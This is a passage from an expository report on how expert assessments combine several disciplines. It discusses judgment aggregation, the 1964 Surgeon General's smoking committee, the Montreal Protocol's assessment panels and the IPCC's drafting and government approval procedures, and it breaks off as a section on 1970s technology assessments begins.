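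Discussion can also remove the discursive dilemma without producing full agreement. List and Pettit describe a case in which an odd number of experts can line up so that, on every statement, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. For example, they might stand in order from most to least worried about pollution. The middle expert is then in the majority on every statement, so the majority's judgements match hers and are just as consistent.

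The philosopher P. D. Magnus objects that voting models treat scientists "merely as separate inputs to an algorithm". Bright, Dang and Heesen (2017), in *A Role for Judgment Aggregation in Coauthoring Scientific Papers*, reply that a vote can test a discussion instead of replacing it. After the coauthors have talked, they should be able to imagine a majority vote on every statement in the paper and get a consistent result, even if they don't all agree with everything. Bright and colleagues confirm in a note that at least two of the three of them support every statement in their own paper.

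Magnus also argues that such votes hide value judgements. Whether evidence is strong enough to support a conclusion depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong, and two scientists can vote the same way with different risks in mind. Bright and colleagues suggest that authors discuss these judgements openly and include them among the statements they vote on. They admit that no paper can list every such judgement.

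*The interdependence of social deliberation and judgment aggregation* (Siebe, 2024) presents two models in which discussion makes individuals more accurate but the group less accurate. For example, if three experts are each right 70 per cent of the time, independently, their majority is right 78 per cent of the time. If they then talk and all adopt the view of a persuasive colleague who is right 75 per cent of the time, each expert becomes more accurate, but the majority is right only 75 per cent of the time because they all make the same mistakes. One precaution is to record each expert's judgement before the discussion as well as after it.

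Many assessments don't need a vote or a single probability. A sponsor may want a range, or an explanation of what is happening and why. The integrator of the dam report could tell the council that the chance of both an affordable repair and a renewed licence is from 0.09 to 0.81, depending mainly on whose judgement the council trusts on each subject. That range is too wide to settle the matter, but it gives the council reason to get a firm price from a builder and ask the state about the licence before voting.

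## When has a divided question received one well-supported answer?

Some assessments have combined several kinds of expertise into a sound answer. In 1964 a committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded from animal experiments, autopsies and population studies that cigarettes cause lung cancer in men. Since 1989, separate panels on science, environmental effects and technology have advised members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

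### A narrower question

In June 1961 the presidents of four American health organisations asked President Kennedy for a commission on tobacco. They wanted a solution that would "interfere least with the freedom of industry or the happiness of individuals", according to AJMC's *Surgeon General's Smoking and Health Turns 50*. A commission would have needed evidence on health and on the tobacco business to find one, and a view on how much weight to give freedom.

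Surgeon General Luther Terry gave his committee a smaller task. In July 1962 he met representatives of health organisations, federal agencies and the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group. They agreed to split the work into two phases, as the committee explains in *Introduction, Summaries, and Conclusions*, the opening part of its report. In the first, scientists would assess "the nature and magnitude of the health hazard" from existing research. Recommendations would wait for the second, because they would require other expertise and concern agencies outside the health field.

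The people at the meeting listed more than 150 scientists and doctors. Any organisation could veto a name without giving a reason, and they took particular care to remove anyone who had taken a public position on smoking. Terry chose ten men from those who remained. Their fields included pathology, surgery, chemistry, pharmacology, epidemiology and statistics, but the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health* notes that none came from psychology or the social sciences.

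This way of choosing members had a drawback. Donald Shopland, who joined the committee's staff straight out of high school, told the Cancer History Project that the members did not know the research and spent their first two meetings working out what to do. Many of them smoked. But the tobacco industry could not easily call the committee biased after helping to select it.

Subcommittees with overlapping membership, rather than single specialists, drafted the committee's first conclusions, which the full committee then debated, revised and adopted. Between November 1962 and December 1963, all ten members met nine times, for two to four days each time. The statistician could challenge the pathologist before either signed anything, unlike in List's distributed procedure, where the teams work separately.

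Shopland's account of the cancer chapter shows why this mattered. Walter Burdette, a surgeon and geneticist, was responsible for the chapter and, in Shopland's view, overemphasized inherited susceptibility. As the deadline approached in the late summer of 1963, the epidemiologist Leonard Schuman took thirty days off to rework it around the population studies. Shopland recalled this sixty years later and clearly agreed with Schuman. If Shopland is right, the same evidence could have produced a very different chapter.

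The members also kept control of the timetable. *Clearing the Air* (LeMaistre, Shopland and Farber, 2024) is a history of the committee co-written by two of its members, Charles LeMaistre and Emmanuel Farber. In an endorsement printed in the book, Ruth Malone, a former editor of the journal *Tobacco Control*, says the committee threatened to resign together at a press conference when officials abruptly shortened the schedule in May 1963. The Bridgewater authors had no comparable power and no officials to use it against.

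### From association to cause

In the chapter *Summaries and Conclusions*, the committee describes the three kinds of evidence it considered. Each had a gap that the others could help fill.

Animal experiments showed that tobacco smoke contains substances that can cause cancer. Condensed smoke produced tumours on the skin of mice and rabbits, and researchers had identified seven cancer-causing compounds in it. But applying tobacco extracts or smoke to animals' lungs did not produce lung cancer, except possibly in dogs.

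Autopsies of smokers showed abnormal cells in the airways, and some of these cells were probably an early stage of cancer. Animals exposed to the compounds developed similar cells before they developed tumours, so the autopsies helped to connect the laboratory results with people.

The population studies showed how much more often smokers died. In 29 retrospective studies, researchers compared the smoking histories of lung cancer patients with those of other people. In seven prospective studies, researchers recorded the smoking habits of 1,123,000 men and tracked their deaths, which reached 37,391. These studies alone could not rule out that something else made people both smoke and get cancer.

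In *Criteria for Judgment*, the Surgeon General's Advisory Committee on Smoking and Health set out five criteria for judging whether an association is causal. It held that statistics cannot prove causation, which is "a matter of judgment", and that no criterion is sufficient alone. It also explained that "cause" did not mean the only cause. The chapter *Cancer* applies each criterion in turn to smoking and lung cancer.

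**Consistency** means that different methods find the same association. The retrospective and prospective studies had different weaknesses, but they agreed. According to the cancer chapter, all 29 retrospective studies found the association, whereas the summary chapter excepts one, a study of women. The exception hardly affects a finding about men, but somebody should have noticed the discrepancy.

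**Strength** is the size of the association. Average smokers had nine to ten times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and heavy smokers at least twenty times. The risk rose with the number of cigarettes smoked a day.

**Specificity** is how well the suspected cause predicts the disease. The committee associated about 90 per cent of lung cancer in men with cigarettes. Critics objected that smoking was linked to too many diseases to be specific to one. The committee replied that smoke is a complex mixture, so it would not be surprising if it caused several.

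The committee also gave its best argument against the idea that a hidden factor explained the link between smoking and lung cancer. Suppose smoking is harmless and lung cancer strikes only people with a certain trait. If 60 per cent of smokers and 20 per cent of non-smokers have the trait, smokers will get the disease three times as often. If people without the trait sometimes get the disease too, the ratio will be below three. A hidden trait therefore can't explain a ninefold risk unless it is at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody had found such a trait.

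**The temporal relationship** matters because a cause must come before its effect. People had usually started smoking many years before doctors found a tumour. The committee admitted that the earliest changes in a smoker's cells might have come before the first cigarette, but it had seen no evidence of this.

**Coherence** means that the explanation fits everything else known about the disease. American lung cancer deaths rose from under 3,000 in 1930 to 41,000 in 1962, following a large rise in cigarette smoking. Men, who had generally taken up cigarettes earlier than women, died of lung cancer at over six times the rate. People who quit had a lower risk than those who continued, and the risk was lower still for those who had quit long ago. One result that did not fit came from Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, who ran some of the leading British studies and had found no link between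 inhaling smoke and lung cancer. Four other studies had found one, and the committee reported the conflict without claiming to resolve it.

The committee then considered the main rival explanation. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher had suggested that the same genes might incline people to smoke and make them prone to lung cancer. Identical twins had more similar smoking habits than fraternal twins, which was compatible with this. But genes could not have changed fast enough, in many countries at once, to explain the rise in deaths since 1900. Fisher's theory also did not easily account for people who quit. The committee conceded that they might differ genetically from people who couldn't, but the theory would then need another set of genes.

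The answer passes the test of whether it depends on the chapters. If former smokers had had the same risk as current smokers, or if tobacco tar had been harmless to animals, Fisher's explanation would have been much harder to dismiss. Later Surgeon General's reports kept and extended the five criteria. *Introduction and Approach to Causal Inference*, a chapter from the 2004 report, adds headings for experiments and for whether a larger dose has a larger effect.

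### Heart disease and nicotine

The committee did not reach a causal finding for every disease linked to smoking. The ratios below compare the death rate of male cigarette smokers with that of non-smokers, using the combined prospective studies:

| Disease | Ratio | The committee's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 10.8 | Smoking is a cause in men |
| Bronchitis and emphysema | 6.1 | Smoking is the most important cause of chronic bronchitis; not established as a cause of emphysema |
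| Cancer of the larynx | 5.4 | Smoking is a significant factor in men |
| Cancer of the oesophagus | 3.4 | Too little evidence to decide |
| Coronary artery disease | 1.7 | Not clear that smoking is a cause |

Coronary disease accounted for 45 per cent of the extra deaths among smokers, compared with 16 per cent for lung cancer, because it was much more common. The question the committee left open, about coronary disease, was therefore the one that affected the most lives.

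It had good reason to hesitate. A trait that is 1.7 times as common among smokers could in principle produce the whole difference, for example if 51 per cent of smokers and 30 per cent of non-smokers had it. High blood pressure, high cholesterol and obesity were already suspected causes of coronary disease. The known short-term effects of nicotine on the heart also did not explain the extra deaths well.

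The committee still gave practical advice, judging it "more prudent from the public health viewpoint" to assume that smoking contributed to coronary deaths than to wait for certainty. Readers could see that the evidence was inconclusive and that the committee was adding a judgement about how to act in the meantime. *Changing Climate* did not separate evidence from judgement in this way.

The report's overall verdict is less clear on this point. It calls smoking a hazard serious enough "to warrant appropriate remedial action", although the committee had no mandate to recommend any. In the same chapter, the committee found no basis for weighing the hazards against the benefits of smoking, which it thought were mainly to mental health. A reader who valued those benefits highly could have accepted every medical finding and still asked why the government should act.

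The committee failed more plainly on nicotine, calling smoking a habituation rather than an addiction. According to Shopland, this judgment came from Maurice Seevers, the member who studied habit-forming drugs, and Seevers relied on the World Health Organization's criteria of the time. Later Surgeon General's reports treated smoking as an addiction, and LeMaistre, who had signed the original report, writes with colleagues of nicotine's "addicting property".

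The committee had some of the relevant evidence, noting that nicotine-free tobacco did not satisfy people who had acquired the habit. But the answer depended largely on how addiction was defined, and the five criteria could not help with that. The committee also declared the evidence "overwhelming" that psychological and social forces largely determine who smokes, though none of its members was a psychologist or social scientist. A vote of the full committee adds little when one specialist brings in a definition and nobody else is equipped to question it.

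### Three panels and one treaty

Governments began acting to protect the ozone layer before they had a joint assessment of it. In the late 1970s the United States, Canada and Sweden restricted spray cans that used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy ozone. American regulators considered these sprays frivolous and expendable, according to a reader's published notes on Edward Parson's chapter on the history of the negotiations, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (1993). The chronology in another history of the same title dates the first negotiating group to 1981 and the first specific proposal to control CFCs to 1983. The first comprehensive scientific assessment and a general treaty, the Vienna Convention, followed in 1985, and the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

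The countries that are parties to the Protocol endorsed four expert panels at their first meeting in May 1989, according to *Assessment Panels of the Montreal Protocol*. The panels on technology and economics merged after 1990, leaving three. The science panel reports on the ozone layer and the chemicals that affect it. A second panel covers the effects of the extra ultraviolet radiation that reaches the ground when ozone thins, and the third covers substitutes for the chemicals and what they cost. Countries deciding whether to phase out a chemical faster need findings from all three panels.

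The panels have sometimes combined their findings in a single text. UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports* (1999), edited by Daniel Albritton and Lambert Kuijpers, presents a decade of their work to decision-makers. But much of the integration happens through questions the parties ask between the large reports.

One such question concerned HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that emissions estimated from atmospheric measurements disagree with the figures countries report. The parties adopted a decision on this, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Plenary presentations* include separate responses to it from the science panel and the technology panel. Scientists can estimate from the air how much gas has escaped, and engineers know how much the factories should be releasing. If the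 two figures don't match, either an estimate is wrong or someone is emitting gas without reporting it. The food and fisheries specialists in Global 2000 weren't asked to compare figures this way until it was too late to change them.

A panel can also use a narrow question to test whether an earlier answer still holds. In 2018 scientists discovered that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising, apparently because of illegal production in north-east China. According to Le Canadian's *Cooling Paradox Must Be Addressed* (2021), the science panel reported in 2021 that these emissions were unlikely to have a statistically significant effect on the ozone layer's recovery. By then the emissions had fallen again. The panel also warned of large gaps in the atmospheric monitoring network, so similar violations elsewhere might go unnoticed.

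The most recent published science assessment, from 2022, projects when the ozone layer will recover if current policies remain in place. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives the dates as about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates would change if countries stopped complying with the treaty.

The next edition will test the forecast. The Antarctic ozone hole of 2026 was the largest in a decade, and The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that researchers estimate it will recover in the 2070s. Government scientists blame an unusually large polar vortex, the ring of cold winds around the pole, and say that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chemical levels had been as high as in 2000. One bad year therefore doesn't refute the long-term trend.

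NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* schedules the new core report for the end of 2026. Under the timetable, the authors had until 30 June to finish the report's final draft, three weeks before a meeting in Geneva to review the executive summary. The reviewers could therefore check the summary against nearly final chapters. But the authors planned to draft the summary's main messages in March, before outside experts had reviewed the second drafts, so they had to be willing to change those messages.

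### What explains the success?

Strong evidence accounts for much of the smoking committee's success. An American study group had concluded by 1957 that heavy smoking causes lung cancer, and Britain's Royal College of Physicians reached a similar conclusion in 1962. Terry's elaborate selection process can't have been necessary to find the answer, because groups chosen in other ways had already found it. The committee's ten members also applied the same criteria to lung cancer and heart disease, and reached a causal finding only for lung cancer, where the association was much stronger.

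That contrast also counts in favour of the procedure. A committee determined to condemn smoking would probably have blamed it for coronary deaths too, and one that wanted to protect the industry could have made more of Fisher's genetic explanation. Debate among all ten members seems to have kept the conclusions close to the evidence, at least where several members understood that evidence.

The procedure may have improved the report's reception more than its accuracy. Earlier reports had reached similar conclusions without ending the controversy. In his foreword to *Clearing the Air*, the health economist Kenneth Warner writes that cigarette consumption fell 15 per cent in the three months after publication, though only 5 per cent over the whole year. But Warner attributes the fall to press coverage, which might have been just as heavy if Terry had chosen the members in the ordinary way.

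The question was also easier than most, partly because Terry had made it so. The committee could consider one disease at a time, and its mistake about nicotine did not affect its finding on lung cancer. Global 2000 could not divide its question as cleanly because farms and factories needed the same oil. The acid rain program had to compare environmental damage with the cost of controls. Terry postponed that kind of comparison, so the committee's report gave the government no help in choosing among warning labels, taxes and limits on advertising.

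The ozone panels also had the advantage that the parties had already committed to a treaty. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2023), an admiring account, attributes the treaty's success partly to starting small and strengthening the rules as knowledge improved. Under this approach, each assessment only has to inform the next adjustment, and later assessments can correct its mistakes. The acid rain program's periodic reports to Congress after 1990 had the same advantage.

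However, a divided question can receive a well-supported answer without a treaty in place to act on it. No law was in place to act on the smoking report, and officials had not decided how to run the second phase, although the Federal Trade Commission had asked for guidance on labels. A treaty also does not guarantee that its members will act on the answer. The technology panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion from the treaty's fund for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026). allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* later reported that the parties had agreed on $695 million, which is little more than half of the panel's lower figure.

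## How does the IPCC turn three working groups' reports into one answer?

The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, divides its subject much as the ozone panels do. Working Group I assesses the physical science of climate change, Working Group II its effects and how people can adapt to them, and Working Group III ways to limit it. Each group publishes a report that may exceed 1,000 pages, and a Synthesis Report then combines the three. The governments that commission the reports also approve the summaries sentence by sentence.

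*Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* reports that the IPCC's assessments involved 782 authors, 66,000 scientific articles and almost 200,000 review comments. Their question is also broad, since the original mandate covered the science of climate change, its social and economic impacts and the possible responses, as Hughes explains in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*. Her report advises the designers of a panel on antimicrobial resistance, and other researchers want a body like the IPCC for digital technologies.

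IPCC summaries must be "policy-relevant but policy-neutral". A policy-neutral report on the dam could describe what would happen if the council kept or removed it, but could not recommend either choice. An IPCC report can therefore be integrated without recommending anything, as long as it answers the questions governments have asked.

### Following the carbon budget

*Changing climate change* traces one claim through this process. The claim is that global temperature rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. If so, any limit on warming implies a limit on total emissions, which researchers call a carbon budget. For example, if every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the earth by half a degree, then limiting further warming to half a degree leaves a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes, which would last 25 years at 40 billion tonnes a year. A fixed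 budget also raises the awkward question of which countries may use what is left.

The procedures of the IPCC (2013) set out who can change what at each step:

| Text | Who writes it | What governments can do |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | A scoping meeting of experts | Decide the scope, outline, timetable and budget |
| Chapters | Author teams | Comment on the second draft, then accept or reject the report as a whole |
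| Technical summary | Authors, led by the working group's bureau | The same as for the chapters |
| Working group's Summary for Policymakers | Authors, led by the group's co-chairs | Approve or block every sentence |
| Synthesis Report, longer text | A team led by the IPCC chair | Go through it section by section and ask for changes |
| Synthesis Report, Summary for Policymakers | The same team | Approve or block every sentence |

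Governments have the most freedom at the beginning, when they can keep a subject out of the outline. They have less control over who writes the report. Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's own elected experts nominate the authors, but the working group's bureau chooses them. For the sixth assessment, the IPCC selected 721 experts from 2,858 nominations, according to *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026).

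Hicks and Ward count 209 lead authors, 50 review editors and more than 600 contributing authors for the Working Group I report of the fifth assessment alone. Proponents of the carbon budget could bring it into chapter 12 of that report because the concept was already established in the scientific literature.

Experts review the first two drafts of a chapter, and governments also review the second. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who cannot be its authors or reviewers. The lead authors are responsible for the content, but they must describe competing views that have significant scientific support. Authors from the other working groups should check any part that overlaps with their subject.

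The chapter 12 team heard through review comments and rumours that some governments disliked the focus on total emissions, and prepared by making sure it had backing for each sentence.

The co-chairs draft the Summary for Policymakers while the authors are still working on the chapters. Governments comment on the draft in writing, and the authors revise it. Delegates and authors then meet to go through it line by line, and every government present has to agree. The authors answer objections and propose new wording there. They can refuse a change that contradicts the chapters, because approval means the summary is consistent with the full report.

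China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil were among the countries that opposed the carbon budget when delegates discussed it in September 2013. One complaint was that a figure plotting temperature against carbon dioxide ignored the other greenhouse gases. The budget was reportedly the last part of the summary that the delegates approved. In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) compared the drafts of eight summaries with the approved versions. The claim about the budget survived, but they found that the passage on cumulative emissions had grown from 145 words to 275.

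Once a working group has approved its summary, the full Panel can't change it. Apart from minor edits, the authors may then alter an accepted chapter only to make it consistent with the summary, and they must list these changes in writing (IPCC, 2024). This rule stops governments from rewriting the chapters, but it also means a chapter sometimes has to follow its summary.

### The Synthesis Report

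Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) describes the Synthesis Report as integrating the most relevant parts of the three working group reports and any special reports from the same cycle. Governments approve the questions around which the Synthesis Report is organised, so its authors have something closer to a fixed question than the working groups do.

The procedures allow 30 to 50 pages for the longer text and 5 to 10 for its Summary for Policymakers. The 2014 summary had more than 9,000 words, not counting its figures and tables, so fitting it into 10 pages would have required over 900 words a page.

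At the approval session, governments first approve the summary provisionally, line by line. They then review the longer text about a page at a time, and the authors change it where it conflicts with the summary or the underlying reports. This order is odd for a summary, because the text it is supposed to condense may have to change to match it. The working group reports are a more independent check, since they already exist and the Synthesis Report has to be consistent with them.

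### How the disciplines connect

The carbon budget is one of several tools the IPCC uses to make results from different disciplines easier to combine. It is useful to all three working groups because it links emissions, which economists project, to temperature, which determines many of the effects.

Scenarios are consistent sets of assumptions about things like population, economic growth and emissions. If climate scientists calculate the warming from one path of emissions and crop scientists estimate the losses from another, nobody can say what harvests to expect on either path. Using the same scenarios solves this problem, but any fault in them then affects everyone's results. For example, Thiagarajan Jayaraman, who represents India at the IPCC, says in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) that the models behind the temperature projections give too little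 weight to rich countries' past emissions and poor countries' need to develop. If he is right, better chapters on rainfall or crops won't correct that fault.

Calibrated language gives ordinary words a fixed meaning. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 per cent, and "virtually certain" at least 99 per cent. Without such a rule, an oceanographer might call a 60 per cent chance "likely" and an economist might use the word only for an 80 per cent chance. Under the procedures, authors should base their wording mainly on the strength of the evidence and how far the literature agrees. Herrando-Pérez et al. (2019) note that the main readers are governments and UN officials, who have no easy way to judge the underlying papers. The rule makes single claims comparable, but an integrator can't use it to work out how probable several "likely" claims are together.

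The "reasons for concern" diagram shows how five kinds of climate risk grow as the world warms: threats to unique ecosystems and cultures, extreme weather, the uneven distribution of harm, total damage worldwide, and large abrupt changes such as the loss of an ice sheet. A reader can pick a level of risk, find the temperature at which it begins, and use the carbon budget to work out roughly how much carbon dioxide the world could still emit before reaching that temperature. These steps use findings from all three working groups.

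Temperature readings can't show when a risk becomes serious, so someone still has to judge that. In *Changing Climate*, the committee left the social effects to one economist. *IPCC Reasons for Concern regarding climate change risks*, by O'Neill, Oppenheimer and colleagues, has seventeen authors, including Gary Yohe, who had also worked on the earlier report. A larger group can still adopt one discipline's habits without anyone noticing, but this is less likely.

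The IPCC can also narrow the question by producing a special report, which can be requested by governments or by the UN climate convention, the treaty under which countries negotiate. Pearce and Mahony (2023) contrast the IPCC's wide-ranging task with these more focused assessments, one of which dealt with 1.5°C of warming. Naming a temperature makes the findings easier to combine because specialists on coral, crops and energy all have to write about the same amount of warming. Surgeon General Terry had similarly made his committee's work easier by asking only about health.

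### The changes to chapter 8

The most famous dispute over an IPCC chapter began when the chapter's author revised it after a meeting about the summary. The chapter, Chapter 8 of the 1995 physical science report, was about whether people were changing the climate. To answer that, scientists had to detect a change too large to be natural variation, then compare its pattern with the patterns that different causes would produce.

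The August 1996 issue of *Physics Today*, the American Institute of Physics's magazine, reported the dispute. Delegates had met in Madrid in late 1995 to discuss the summary. Immediately afterwards, Benjamin Santer, who led the chapter, spent two days in a hotel room in England reading comments and revising his text. The comments had arrived between 9 October and the end of the meeting.

The Global Climate Coalition, an American industry group, compared the October draft with the published chapter and called the result "scientifically cleansed". It claimed the changes obscured or deleted analysis that cast serious doubt on whether scientists could attribute climate change to people. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that he had never seen "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process".

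Santer took full responsibility for the changes but denied that they had altered the chapter's tone or content or broken any rules. He said that some people in Madrid had seemed to misinterpret the chapter wilfully, and that he had delivered the revisions before the full plenary in Rome that December. In a reply to Seitz, he and forty other authors and contributors argued that IPCC procedures required the authors to respond to comments.

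The published chapter concluded that the evidence "now points towards a discernible human influence on global climate". The next sentence added that important uncertainties limited scientists' ability to say how large the influence was. This is a cautious conclusion, and the coalition's spokesman said the coalition didn't oppose the report's conclusions. He complained that the changes made the claim look more certain than it was.

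Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Santer was defending his own work, and Seitz chaired a conservative think tank whose pamphlets on global warming were not peer reviewed. Santer said Seitz had never contacted him or the other lead authors before publishing. Hughes reports that in Madrid the coalition seemed to be working with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations to slow the session. The IPCC later restricted outside groups' right to speak during line-by-line approval.

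Santer's explanation accounts for the changes without political manipulation, since chapter authors are supposed to respond to comments. But the timing was unfortunate, because when an author revises a chapter after a long argument about its summary, outsiders can't easily tell whether the evidence or the argument changed his mind. The present rule requiring a written list of late changes helps, because critics can at least see what the authors changed.

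### The Himalayan glaciers

The 2007 assessment predicted that the Himalayas would lose all their glaciers within a few decades, which was badly wrong. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* lists this error among the events that damaged trust in the IPCC and led it to change its procedures.

The IPCC invited the InterAcademy Council to review how the panel worked, and the council published its report on 31 August 2010. In November 2011 the IPCC (2011) adopted revised procedures for reviewing drafts and approving summaries, among other things. The 2013 version of the procedures contains a protocol for investigating suspected errors and a separate annex on how authors may use literature, including work that has not been peer reviewed.

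Line-by-line approval does little to prevent a mistake like this because a summary can accurately repeat an error in the chapters, as with the reactor study. To find the error, a reviewer has to check the original source, which is one of tens of thousands of references.

### What governments add and remove

In 2014 governments removed three figures and ten panels from the authors' draft of Working Group III's summary, according to Mach and colleagues. These showed greenhouse gas emissions by region and by countries' income, and delegates could not agree on them. Countries were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement at the time, and a chart that groups countries by income can influence which of them people expect to cut emissions.

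Leaving a figure out of the summary doesn't make the chapters inconsistent with the summary, so the deletion gave the authors no reason to change the full report. Specialists could still find emissions by country group there, but a minister who read only the summary might not know the full report included them.

Deletions on this scale are unusual. All eight summaries that Mach and colleagues studied grew between the draft that governments reviewed and the approved version, by 17 to 53 per cent. Even sensitive passages usually became longer:

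| Subject | Summary | Words in the draft | Words approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rise in temperature | Physical science, 2013 | 132 | 217 |
| The apparent pause in warming | Physical science, 2013 | 54 | 128 |
| Global economic impacts | Impacts, 2014 | 113 | 259 |
| The climate convention's objective | Impacts, 2014 | 445 | 593 |
| The climate convention's objective | Synthesis, 2014 | 156 | 0 |
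| International cooperation | Mitigation, 2014 | 677 | 233 |

The UN climate convention's objective is to prevent dangerous climate change. Governments approved a box of findings relevant to that objective in the summary of the impacts report, but removed a shorter box from the summary of the Synthesis Report. The omission matters more in the Synthesis Report because deciding what is dangerous requires findings from all three working groups.

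Mach and colleagues also classified 886 revisions to the 2014 impacts summary. The authors made 598 of them before the approval session, in response to written comments, mostly for clarity, rigour and explanation. The other 288 came during the session and more often made the text relevant to policy or added examples. This suggests that many of the changes governments prompt improve a summary. But the researchers relied on their own inside knowledge of why people had made each change, and insiders may be inclined to see political edits as helpful.

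Word counts can also mislead. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* gives an example from the 2023 Synthesis Report. A draft sentence said that electricity from solar panels and wind was "now cheaper than energy from fossil fuels in many regions". After strong Saudi objections, the sentence instead said that keeping high-emission systems "may, in some regions and sectors, be more expensive" than switching to low-emission ones. Mach and colleagues' method would record this as a slight expansion, from 16 words to 18, even though the new sentence no longer mentions solar, wind or fossil fuels.

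Besides Saudi Arabia, China and the United States also significantly altered the summary that year, according to the Japan Times (2023). Its account came from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the only news organisation allowed to observe the session.

Crippa and Bayer studied the written comments that governments send before a session. Governments made 4,954 comments on the 40-page draft of the 2022 mitigation summary. Of the 3,646 that could be analysed most reliably, the summary's authors incorporated 31 per cent, and 8 per cent led to deletions. The authors were more likely to accept a government's comment when some of them worked in that country. They accepted 37 per cent of American comments, 37 per cent of German comments and 43 per cent of Australian comments.

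Crippa and Bayer take this as a sign of bias, and suggest that authors favour their home governments because governments influence appointments and research funding. But when they ran an experiment in which IPCC authors judged comments from randomly chosen countries, they found no favouritism. They think this is because the authors were deciding alone and could not justify their decisions by pointing to the full report. Another possibility is that countries with many IPCC authors also have many experts to help write good comments.

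Crippa and Bayer counted any change that addressed a comment as an acceptance, so their 31 per cent includes improvements as well as political concessions. For instance, the United States asked why solar power had a smaller share of the electricity market than wind when their capacities were similar. The authors added an explanation that wind produces about twice as much electricity for the same capacity.

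### Is government approval worth the cost?

Critics also raise an objection that comparing drafts can't test. *A simple climate change model for the concerned public* argues that assessments this large are bound to be conservative, because scientists risk less by underestimating a danger than by exaggerating it, and groups that want to avoid public disagreement tend to leave out the highest estimates. If so, scientists omit some findings before any delegate sees them, and removing governments from the process wouldn't change that.

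Defenders of approval say it gives governments a stake in the findings. Hughes describes member governments as co-producers of the reports, who learn the science partly by commenting on it. *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten*, an article on the Swiss financial site cash.ch, notes that once governments have accepted the findings, they all recognise them as a factual basis. A delegation that has agreed to a sentence can't easily dispute it later in treaty negotiations. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995 lacked this advantage.

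John Houghton, a member of the IPCC's Bureau, went further in 2007, claiming that nobody had changed a summary for political or ideological reasons. That is hard to believe of the 2014 mitigation summary. Crippa and Bayer surveyed IPCC authors, and only 10 per cent of them considered the summaries purely scientific.

Approval seems to protect readers from false statements better than from omissions. Each sentence needs the consent of every government and of the authors, who can insist that the chapters support it, so it is hard to add a claim that the chapters contradict. Each main statement also ends with references to chapter sections, so readers can trace it. But any determined government can keep a true statement out, and the consistency rule doesn't prevent this. Readers can reasonably trust what an IPCC summary says and still look in the chapters for what it leaves out, especially on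 subjects that divide governments, such as which countries emit the most.

Outsiders can also find omissions by comparing versions of a report, because the IPCC publishes its review drafts, the comments and the authors' replies after it accepts the report.

### The seventh assessment

Governments are now arguing about when the next reports should appear. Countries will review their progress under the Paris Agreement at the UN climate talks in November 2028. The scientists who lead the working groups have proposed finishing all three reports by September 2028. According to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026), countries including Saudi Arabia, India and Russia want the reports on impacts and mitigation in 2029 instead.

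Supporters of the later date say a rushed schedule would exclude scientists from poorer countries, who do IPCC work unpaid and often with few resources. The leaders of the working groups tried to meet this concern with a revised plan, described in Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*, that allowed longer review periods and more time between approval sessions, but several governments still opposed it. On the other side, ministers from 35 mostly European and small-island nations criticised countries with "entrenched interests" in a letter quoted in ETV Bharat's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026). Both sides have a point about the process, since a late assessment may have no influence, as happened with the acid rain program, and one that excludes many countries' scientists may lack credibility there. But many of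 the governments asking for delay also depend heavily on fossil fuels, so it is hard to separate the argument about fairness from their interest in a later report.

The United States, formerly the IPCC's biggest funder, left in January 2026. In March the remaining governments put off a review of the procedures to later sessions (IPCC, 2026). In October they met in Addis Ababa and failed for the sixth time since 2024 to agree on a timetable. They resumed online in December and settled the 2027 budget, which allows work on all the planned reports to continue. Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026) reports that they postponed the decision on the timetable again, to a session in Singapore in March 2027.

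Even on the earlier schedule, negotiators at the 2028 talks would have at most three separate reports and their summaries. The IPCC plans to publish the Synthesis Report that combines them in 2029.

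## What have studies of assessment teams found?

The outcome of each assessment described so far has several possible explanations. The 1964 smoking committee, for example, had strong evidence, a narrow question and ten members who debated the conclusions together, and nobody can tell from one committee how much each mattered. Some researchers have tried to find out by comparing many assessments or watching teams at work.

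### Twenty-four technology assessments

In the 1970s the US government paid for studies of how new technologies might affect society. Rossini, Porter and colleagues (1978), in *Development of Frameworks for Integrating the Disciplinary Components of Technology Assessments*, examined all 24 of these studies that the National Science Foundation had funded at $120,000 or more. The studies' subjects included earthquake prediction, hog farming, electronic funds transfer and no-fault car insurance.

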